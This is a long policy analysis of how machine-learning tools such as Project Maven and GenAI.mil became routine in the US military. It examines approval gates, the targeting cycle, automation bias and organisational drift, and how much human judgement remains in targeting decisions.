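# How AI Tools Become Routine in Armed Forces, and What Happens to Human Judgement When Speed Is the Goal

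## How software reaches a military network, and what it means for it to become routine

Armed forces use machine-learning software to draft memos, search regulations, sort surveillance video, propose plans for operations and rank possible targets. This software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The best-documented cases come from the United States, but Israel, the United Kingdom and NATO have also bought or built such systems. Many of these tools started as trials or office aids and became ordinary equipment within a few years. The route matters because each approval along the way covers only some questions about a tool, and it's possible that nobody asks the rest.

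### Office software, decision support and weapons

Enterprise IT means the computer systems an organisation uses for its ordinary business, such as email, contracts, personnel files and policy search. An operational system is one that people use to plan or run military operations, including intelligence, command and targeting. Much operational software is decision support, which gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally decides. A weapon system delivers force.

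Suppose a headquarters buys a tool that searches and summarises documents, and clerks use it to look up travel rules. Then an intelligence officer loads two years of reports on an armed group and asks which buildings the group uses. The code is the same, but enterprise IT has become decision support. If the list of buildings goes to the people who plan strikes, the tool is part of targeting, and if the list goes directly to a drone that attacks the first building on it, the tool is a component of a weapon. An outdated document that might have cost a clerk a hotel refund can now put a building the group no longer uses on a strike list.

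Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, rank such uses by the seniority of the people whose work the software takes over. Spotting a vehicle in an image was a job for junior staff, finding patterns in enemy movements was one for trained analysts, and setting out scenarios and recommending courses of action was one for senior analysts. Their subject is the decision to go to war, but the ranking also fits targeting. They also discuss whether software that only makes recommendations needs legal review. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers can dispute whether that phrase covers such software, but Müller and colleagues think it arguably does.

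### The gates

Software needs an authority to operate, a formal security approval, before it may run on a US military network. Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), military organisations may operate only systems with a current authorisation, and the authorising official who grants it must work for the government. Katherine Carroll's *Outpaced* (2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the steps. A programme finds an official with the right authority and rates the sensitivity of its data. It then picks security controls from a catalogue of more than 1,000, of which several hundred usually apply. Once it has built them in, it submits the evidence to an assessor. The official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the programme must monitor the system for as long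 as it runs.

The approval covers a specific use by specific people. Carroll points out that the same software needs a separate authorisation for a different mission, and that using data from the most closely held intelligence channels also requires authorisation from the intelligence agencies. So in principle, someone reviews the search tool again when it moves from travel rules to intelligence reports.

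That person checks security, meaning whether an adversary could get in or data could get out. Developmental and operational testing cover whether the summaries are right. The first checks whether the system meets its specification, and the second checks whether it works for real users in realistic conditions. The authorisation process feeds into both kinds of test but, under the 2022 framework, does not replace either.

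Even the security assessment can be anything from a verbal approval over the phone to a physical audit, according to Carroll, who says assessors already struggle with ordinary cloud software and expects them to struggle more with AI. Significant updates may have to go back to the official, but nobody has precisely defined "significant", so a programme manager can release an update without asking first. This is a serious gap for an AI tool, because changing the underlying model can change every answer it gives.

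In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement framework with five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it includes stress testing before a system reaches full operating capability, and automated monitoring from the day of deployment. The chart in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches the test phase to the old security-assessment step, so testing probably still focuses mostly on security.

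A tool must also be approved for the network it will run on. The Pentagon assigns sensitive but unclassified data to impact levels 4 and 5, with level 5 including national security systems. Secret information sits on separate classified networks, where few commercial AI models are approved. Approval at one level does not carry over to the next. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product in August 2026 after months of security testing, and that the approval was for unclassified work.

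Finally, software needs stable funding to become routine. An experiment runs on research funds or a short contract. A program of record is an acquisition programme with its own approved budget line. It is much harder to drop because it has a manager, users who plan around it and a place in next year's budget request. Project Maven, which began with drone video, is the best-known AI tool to have become a program of record. Funding and security approval also reinforce each other. Carroll found that authorising officials tend to prioritise programmes with stable, multi-year funding, and that a system with one year's funding may get only a one-year authorisation, although three years is possible.

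All this takes time, and the delay can itself cause harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that "software was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died", while fixes for known faults awaited authorisation. That is one person's belief about a cause, but the mechanism is plausible, because slow approval holds back repairs as well as new risks. Nobody can say with confidence how long approval takes. Carroll looked for government figures and found none. The closest available evidence is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which timelines ran to as much as 36 months and more than half the projects lost time just getting access to the right portals.

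### From a possible target to a strike

How long a person must spend on the software's output depends on the targeting cycle, the sequence that leads from a possible target to a strike and its aftermath, rather than on any of these gates. Armed forces divide the cycle differently, but six steps cover the essentials.

1. **Find.** Analysts, sensors or software turn up a possible target.
2. **Identify.** Analysts establish what it is, exactly where it is and who uses it.
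3. **Check.** In target vetting, people ask whether the intelligence is accurate and current. US doctrine adds validation, in which staff ask whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims.
4. **Approve.** A commander with the necessary authority decides.
5. **Strike.** A crew carries out the attack, and may still see a reason to stop.
6. **Assess.** Analysts judge the damage and whether to strike again.

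The commander at step 4 normally relies on the file from step 3 and does not redo the work, so the signature looks the same even if vetting becomes less thorough.

A cycle can also run smoothly on a bad premise. *Target Practice* (Lindsay 2017) draws on Jon Lindsay's active duty with a US special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008. The unit's routine for finding and raiding alleged insurgents reinforced the view of the war it had arrived with and did not help it understand the politics of Anbar province. The raids continued through a period when working with the local population arguably mattered more.

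The law of armed conflict places three duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. The 1977 protocol sets them out, and the United States accepts their substance although it never ratified the protocol.

- **Distinction:** they may direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
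- **Feasible precautions:** they must do what is practicable to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

What counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances, including the time and information available. The strongest case for speed is that software can make more verification feasible, for example by finding the one report showing that a barracks became a clinic. The same software also lets a staff process five times as many targets with the same total amount of checking. The technology does not determine which of the two a headquarters will choose.

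The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a system's output before anyone acts on it. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* objects that a decision is the product of a process, not a single moment, so software that selects and orders the information has shaped the result before anyone approves it. With the search tool, a commander sees the eight buildings on the list but not the reports the tool passed over.

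Automation bias makes this worse. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Experimenters have measured two resulting errors, following a wrong recommendation and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A human-in-the-loop rule ensures that a person approves a decision, but it cannot by itself ensure human consideration, which is the time, attention and doubt that a person gives to a decision before approving it.

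### Vaughan: a risk that passes every review

Normalisation is the process by which people come to treat an exceptional or risky practice as ordinary and stop questioning it. The best-known account comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the rockets' manufacturer, had advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought managers had broken rules under pressure, but found in the archives that people had consistently followed the rules.

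Vaughan's 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision describes a sequence that repeated for years. Engineers saw a sign of danger, such as erosion of a seal. They formally recorded it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next review used the last accepted level of damage as its baseline, so the standard fell a long way without anyone deciding to lower it.

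In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives three reasons why nobody noticed. First, the warnings were hard to interpret. A flight with damage might be followed by one with none, a strange incident looked like a one-off, and recurring damage began to look like normal operation. Second, NASA had a culture of production, in which schedule and cost counted alongside engineering. It halted flights for clear threats such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. Third was what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the erosion, but the senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for the analysis, so each review endorsed the one below it.

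In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after insulating foam had struck its wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and NASA had grown used to it, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). This second accident with the same organisational history strongly supports Vaughan's theory, although the support is not fully independent because she worked on the board's staff.

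Evidence that Vaughan's theory applies to a military AI tool would come mostly from dated records. These would show that officials noted a specific kind of error and accepted it, then cited that decision to accept a higher rate of the same error, while overseers relied on the programme's own figures. If nobody recorded the error, or somebody hid it, the theory doesn't fit the case.

### Snook: a practice that leaves the rule behind

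On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and controllers in an AWACS radar aircraft were responsible for both flights. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, reconstructs the last minutes. The lead pilot queried the helicopters electronically but got no steady friendly reply. He flew past them, checked a book of silhouettes and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. His wingman radioed "tally two", which the lead pilot heard as confirmation, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The rules of engagement required the lead pilot to report the unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS and wait for that officer's approval before firing,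 but he did neither.

The controllers gave no warning either. One handled aircraft on the way to the zone, another handled aircraft inside it, and the first was supposed to hand over any aircraft that crossed into it. The controllers had stopped doing this for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the edge and two handovers per trip seemed a waste, but that day the Black Hawks flew deep inside the zone.

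Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, called this practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Tiffany Bisbey's honours thesis, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (2014), sets out the four stages of Snook's model. Planners first write tight rules for the worst case. People follow the rules and find that they fit ordinary days badly. Each group then adapts its practice to local needs, and each day without trouble reinforces the change. Finally, a rare event makes the groups depend on one another. Each assumes that the others are following the written rules, and the system fails. The usual response is to write more rules, which starts the cycle again.

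Leveson and colleagues dispute parts of Snook's account. Snook traced the missed handover to a broken terminal that had separated the two controllers, but Leveson and colleagues reply that crews kept helicopters with the first controller even when the two controllers sat side by side. They also found that nobody had ever established handover procedures for helicopters. The Black Hawks had entered the zone ahead of the fighters' sweep under an official exception that the fighter pilots had never heard of. So some of what looks like drift was the absence of a rule or an official exception to one.

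Anyone looking for drift around an AI tool therefore needs a written procedure, such as two independent checks per target, and logs or testimony showing that people came to do only one check, without an order and for reasons that made sense in their situation. If a commander openly cut the checks to one, that is a policy change rather than drift, and responsibility for it is much easier to assign.

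Both theories come from working backwards from disasters. Bisbey noted that everything known about practical drift came from studying accidents after the event, and organisations that drift for decades without an accident are not investigated in this way. We therefore can't tell from either theory how often drift ends badly. The theories are also harder to apply to AI, because its errors can be harder to detect. NASA's engineers could examine the O-rings when a shuttle came home, but Müller and colleagues observe that with AI advice on going to war, nobody can establish what would have happened otherwise. Targeting is somewhere in between. Damage assessment shows fairly soon whether the bomb hit the building, but finding out who was inside can take months, if anyone investigates. The harder errors are to detect, the weaker a long record without known failures is as evidence that the tool,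 or the checking around it, is sound.

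## Project Maven: from labelling drone video to a permanent targeting platform

Project Maven is the US military's best-known programme for applying machine learning to intelligence and targeting. In 2017 its task was to label objects in drone video. By 2026 all 11 US combatant commands had its main product, the Maven Smart System. These commands are the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a speciality such as transport, and their staffs use the system to follow a battle on a map, pick targets and match weapons to them. The data company Palantir supplies the software.

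Much of the public history comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose 2026 book on the programme draws on more than 200 interviews. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and wonders whether insiders sometimes gave Manson a selective account.

### Drone video, Google and Palantir

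Project Maven began because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, proposed software that would find objects in the footage. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, approved the project in April 2017, and Cukor ran it until late 2021.

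Officials described Maven as an aid to intelligence analysts that had nothing to do with targeting. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said she could trace "quite robustly" that targeting was the intention. If she is right, the people in charge planned the later widening of Maven's uses and the public description lagged behind their plans, so the widening was not practical drift in Snook's sense.

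The first algorithms reached the field at the end of 2017 and performed poorly. In Somalia, the labels flickered on and off because the software processed each video frame separately. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, recounts that the software also mistook clouds for flying school buses. The operators disconnected it. Someone from Maven then worked beside them and persuaded them to try again, and during a live raid the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

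Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much better figure, about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. The two figures could both be true. Suppose the footage contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also draws boxes around 100 rocks and shadows. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its boxes are wrong. Neither figure comes with a definition, so this is only one way to reconcile them, but it shows why an accuracy rate is hard to interpret without a count of false alarms.

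New software had to pass many cybersecurity and process checks before it could go onto old military systems, and the team cut corners where it could. According to Manson, Cukor's rule was not to break the law, but he "didn't mind so much" about breaking policy.

By 2018 more than 60 sites were using Maven. That year Google employees protested when they learned that their company supplied it with algorithms, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The decision had little effect on the use of the algorithms. Google's work supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained the same algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

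The larger effect was that Cukor took his idea for the display to Palantir, whose software he had used in Afghanistan. He had wanted Google to build it as a kind of Google Earth for war. Palantir developed a pilot over about six months in competition with other companies. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he disputes, and Manson understands that nobody upheld the accusation.

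Before the new display, Maven's labels had mostly appeared inside whatever program analysts already used to watch video. The display also let users click on a detected object, take its coordinates and aim at it. Cukor pushed for this, and *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes the decision as controversial even within the Maven team.

### Scarlet Dragon and the move to artillery

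The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven. Cukor preferred the 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, because its commander, General Michael Kurilla, and its artillery coordinator, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, wanted to connect intelligence directly to weapons fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies what followed, drawing on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and observation of a development exercise. The change of direction caused friction, partly because money the intelligence community had planned to use went to artillery instead.

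In his 2017 memo, Work had asked for machine learning "across operations", a phrase broad enough to cover guns as well as video. Seventy percent of the funding came through a flexible Army research contract that let the team set goals instead of fixed requirements. Probasco credits this kind of contracting with making the switch from intelligence to targeting possible. It also meant that Maven didn't first have to become a new acquisition programme.

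The corps developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, says they began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters. Each exercise moved from simulations to live fire at practice targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reports that in 2020 soldiers destroyed a tank that an AI program had located and identified, a first for the Army. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says the time needed to pass on targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute.

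Companies updated the software in 90-day cycles, soldiers tried each new version, and a separate contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested it continuously. This gave users influence over the tool. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm perform worse, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped.

Frequent software updates also made it harder to approve the system as a fixed product. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the corps developed 62 updates during a ten-month deployment, about one every five days. Carroll found that nobody has precisely defined which updates are significant enough to go back to the official who authorised a system.

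After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps began using in war the tool it had used in exercises. It deployed to Germany and passed locations to Ukraine, which decided what to strike. The Americans called these "points of interest" to avoid the legal term "target". They sent Ukraine 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. The algorithms had been poor at recognising tanks in snow, so the team gathered new imagery and asked technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. The team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine.

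After that, Maven spread through ordinary administrative decisions. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the computer vision work, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the Smart System's licences. NGA's part became a program of record in 2023, but the Smart System did not.

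In May 2024 the CDAO awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to take the Smart System from prototype to production, starting with a $153 million order, as Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* reports. The contract initially covered five combatant commands. An Army research laboratory added a $100 million contract to widen access across the services, according to GovConWire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion*. A year after the first award, the Pentagon raised the main contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The ceiling is the most the government may order, so it reflects expected need rather than actual spending.

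NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Manson (2026) reported in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* that by March 2026 every US combatant command had the system and American forces were using it widely against Iran.

Maven is now also expanding into enterprise IT. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said his department was adding logistics, readiness, supply-chain and budgeting data to it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). One reason was that the Iran war had shown that planners needed to see 90 days of munitions stocks when they planned operations. But the expansion also means office data and target lists increasingly sit in the same system, so an error in one may spread more easily to the other.

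### How a detection becomes a strike

The process starts with data feeds, which can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected 179 feeds to its version of Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Previously, staff watched eight or nine separate systems and copied information between them by hand, which GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis.

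Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as rocket launchers and draw a yellow box around each one. After a satellite passes over and an algorithm processes its image, everyone on the staff receives the detections in real time, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

A person then confirms or rejects the label. One officer described agreeing with the software in a quick rhythm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." CSIS calls this step "human validation", but in US targeting doctrine "validation" means a later check on the attack itself. At this stage the analyst may only be agreeing that the object in the box is a launcher, which doesn't establish whether the supporting intelligence is current or who else is nearby. Those questions are left to target vetting and the later legal checks, which a headquarters must still make time for.

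Once the user selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. It then sends a strike request up the chain of command. After someone with the authority approves it, the user can order the strike from the same screen, watch the result through the sensor feeds and store the damage assessment.

Manson looked at this sequence in 2023 and 2024 and found six points where people had traditionally been involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike.

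Large language models, which generate text and answer questions in ordinary language, were added later. They run through a Palantir product layered over the map, and Anthropic's Claude has been the model behind it. Staff can ask questions about their own documents, build assistants for particular jobs or request possible courses of action. Another tool helps them apply the rules for releasing intelligence to allies. Manson told Bateman that the language models speed up the steps around finding targets with computer vision, but do not find the targets that way themselves.

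This layer probably makes checking harder. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the image underneath it in a few seconds. To verify a language model's summary of a pattern across thousands of detections, the analyst has to go back through a large share of them, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

### The measurements

Probasco reports that in Scarlet Dragon, about 20 people using the Smart System matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US war in Iraq that began in 2003. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

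Even if the comparison is rough, a hundredfold difference shows that the system saves a great deal of labour. But Probasco does not define "performance", and her paper leaves out operational details because the system is in use. Kurilla judged the project by how efficient its targeting was. The comparison is also between exercises and a war. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon practised filtering out unlawful targets, but nobody lived in the practice targets, so the exercise could not show how often a 20-person cell would miss a family in the building.

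Army leaders hope for 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. GAO reports that the corps processed 55 targets a day in a real operation. Corps officials believed that more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting data tools from a series of Pentagon experiments. These figures all measure output, and none is an error rate.

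The best-known accuracy figures date from 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The training data came disproportionately from deserts, and performance fell elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models had a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan but 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

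These numbers don't show that the software makes a targeting staff less accurate. The software can search images that no analyst would have opened, and a person can correct its labels, so the two together might do better than either alone. To find out, testers would need to compare analysts with and without the system on the same images, and count both missed objects and false alarms.

False alarms were a problem in Ukraine. Long after the Americans began using Maven there, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, staff would have to reject 1,000 false detections in an area 10 kilometres by 10.

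CSIS writes that the system's performance has "improved dramatically" since the 2024 assessment, which is plausible given how quickly computer vision has advanced, but it gives no newer accuracy rate. The 2024 figures are therefore out of date, and no comparable public figures have replaced them.

User numbers need similar care. In 2025 NGA's director said that about 20,000 people used the Smart System, four times as many as a year earlier, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*. CSIS later estimated the total at roughly 80,000, not by counting users but by applying to the 2025 figure a claim by Palantir, the supplier, that the number doubles every six months. Neither figure separates people who choose targets from people who use the system for other tasks, such as locating a fuel convoy.

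### The order to make it permanent

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a four-page memo ordering that the Maven Smart System become a program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that the memo contained almost two dozen instructions. Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clarify who is accountable for the system.

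The status can help with both, because it puts the system in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan and gives it an office that must answer questions about it. But the wording is a promise about future testing, and does not include the results of earlier tests, a maximum error rate or the name of the person who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

The memo also directed NGA to hand administration and oversight of the system to a programme office in the CDAO, and the Army to manage the contracts. The undersecretary for research and engineering replaced NGA as authorising official. Feinberg gave the same directorate the power to change the memo's deadlines if a transition task would harm delivery of the system to its users. The directorate therefore has to judge the system's security while also protecting the delivery schedule, and these duties can conflict. One former senior defence official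 told DefenseScoop that they suspected the rush had left "a lot of flaws" on the security side.

Training for Maven had already fallen behind its use. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, Probasco explains that the military services tend not to organise training and maintenance until something is a program of record. She also thinks Maven grew so quickly because it had little structure, and that earlier program status would have slowed it. As a result, every combatant command was using Maven before the Army had a standard course for its operators. The day after Feinberg signed the memo, Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, described an eight-hour course that instructors were still developing.

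The abbreviation in DefenseScoop's headline stands for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies. Feinberg's memo made AI-enabled decision-making the cornerstone of that plan. Eleven months earlier, GAO had found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide investment in the plan or measure its progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to it. Others worried about vendor lock, in which the military depends so heavily on one supplier that switching becomes very expensive. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations fully and the third partly.

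So the memo tied a popular product to a goal that auditors could not measure. The former official also saw a risk that permanent status could move the system from showing commanders an intelligence picture to commanding forces, which the official called "two fundamentally different things". In practice, this move was already under way. In a public demonstration that March, Stanley went from identifying a target to acting on it in the same program.

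There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the September deadline. On 5 August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that Colonel Molly Solsbury had taken charge of the system. An official told the outlet that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", which suggests that the transition was still incomplete eight weeks before the deadline.

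The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 is a clearer sign that the Smart System is becoming permanent. It included more than $1.5 billion to expand access to the system. CSIS puts the total at $2.3 billion, but that also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system. Both figures are requests to Congress, not money spent.

### Whether speed came without a loss of rigour

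CSIS claims that the system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its immediate support is that the system is designed to let people assign tasks and validate the AI's labels. This shows that people have a chance to check the labels, but not how long they take or how many mistakes they catch.

Cukor offers a better argument. He told an interviewer in March 2026 that before these tools, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that is roughly right, software could make targeting much faster without reducing the time people spend considering each target. If a target used to take 100 minutes, including 3 for analysis, a tenfold increase in speed would leave 10 minutes, and the analyst could still have the original 3 or more.

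By the same arithmetic, if collection took no time at all, the process could become about 33 times faster without reducing the 3 minutes. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, those gains would make the process 50 times faster and leave 2 minutes per target. The numbers are too rough to prove that analysts have lost time, but they suggest that saved paperwork cannot fully explain the speeds Maven's supporters now describe with the same number of staff. If so, the software must be doing some of the analysis, and rigour depends on how well it does that.

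Maven sometimes outperforms a human analyst. In one case, US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view, 40 seconds after he first became visible. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second. This is the best kind of case for speed, because faster detection would have left more time to call off the strike. But it is only one clip, and a test on a large set of similar clips would be far more informative.

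Manson told NPr (2026) that she had heard the military could control the system's errors rather well, and that this claim "needs to be continually tested". In her interview with Hendrix, she said outsiders would need evidence including how long the military spends on each decision and how many separate sources it uses to vet each target. Supporters of Maven told her the system tags every piece of data so investigators can trace what happened. If so, the Pentagon could probably calculate much of this from its own logs, and could check whether it spent less time on each target as the number of targets rose.

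## GenAI.mil: chatbots and agents for the Pentagon's office work

GenAI.mil is a website on the Pentagon's unclassified network that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. It began as a tool for office work, unlike Maven, which began in intelligence and is now taking in office data. About 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by September 2026, mostly for paperwork such as job descriptions, where a mistake will not kill anyone. But the platform made language models ordinary across the department in under a year, while officials published almost nothing about how often the models are wrong. The Pentagon now plans to put the same kind of models on its classified networks.

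### The platform and the tools before it

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a single model, a government version of Google's Gemini. Users need a military identity card, and a green banner on the page lists what they may and may not share (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). They can chat, upload files, run longer research tasks and return to old conversations (CDO Magazine, 2026). The platform also offers retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and the model bases its answer on them.

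The platform is approved at impact level 5, so staff may enter controlled unclassified information, the government's term for sensitive material that isn't secret. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that prompts stay inside the government's environment and do not train the company's public models.

ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Breaking Defense reported in February that Grok was already on the site, but Pentagon officials still described it as a future addition in April, so most staff probably got it in August. The Pentagon had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but a contract dispute ended that plan.

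The armed forces were using language models before GenAI.mil. In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to look for safe uses of them, and the services later ran their own tools, including the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) calls these efforts fragmented. One official told the outlet that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was shutting down. Another official rated Gemini among the best models the military had given its staff.

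There is a reasonable case for buying one commercial platform. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, from the Army War College, reports that the performance of Donovan, an earlier language-model tool, did not improve, and criticises procurement that leaves units experimenting with inadequate systems. According to Task & Purpose, the Army's doctrine writers began with CamoGPT because it was the only tool that could handle controlled information, and have since moved to GenAI.mil.

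In June, the Pentagon's AI office also moved GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said the move would make policy search available to every employee and help bring in new users. Someone who only wants to look up a travel rule now goes to the site that hosts the chatbots.

### How many people use it

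About six months after the launch, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". Based on this, The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users. That figure is almost certainly too high, because in September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million people "have used" GenAI.mil and that about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

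Other official figures fit Mazol's reading. A Pentagon official counted 1.1 million "unique users" in February, another counted 1.2 million "discrete users" in April, and CDAO wrote in June that more than 1.6 million people "have used" the platform. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave nearly the same total in early July as Mazol did in September, so apparently few people tried the platform for the first time between those dates.

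The volume of use supports the same conclusion. CDO Magazine reported that by May, 1.3 million users had entered more than 57 million prompts, or roughly half a million per working day since the launch. If the 1.1 million people who had tried the platform by early February had each entered one prompt per working day after that, they would have produced more than 80 million by late May. Traffic would have had to at least triple for 1.5 million people to be daily users at around that time. Even half a million daily users would have averaged only about one prompt each, so either use grew over the summer or many of the "power users" do not use the platform very heavily.

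Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) appeared two days after Mazol spoke. A weekly figure of 2 million is consistent with an all-time total of 1.7 million only if 300,000 people joined almost at once, or if the official was counting something other than individuals, such as log-ins.

The starting figure of 80,000 is also unreliable. Michael dated it to December 2025, which makes it look like a count of GenAI.mil's first users. Mazol said it was the number of people using generative AI, on models that military laboratories had built, when the second Trump administration took office almost a year earlier. It also leaves out troops who had been using public chatbots for work, as some told DefenseScoop they or their colleagues had. For them, GenAI.mil replaced one chatbot with another, which improves security because their drafts no longer go to a public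 service.

### Posters, orders and a shortage of staff

On launch day, a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on Pentagon computers. Some staff suspected a hack or a security test. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then wrote to the department that he expected every member to log in, learn the tool and use it immediately. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day," he wrote. Posters showed him pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam.

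DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that five of the six branches had made GenAI.mil their preferred platform within two months. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to a different department. A Navy spokesperson called GenAI.mil the "mandated platform" for all the department's users. Michael's staff also collected and circulated examples of how people were using the tool.

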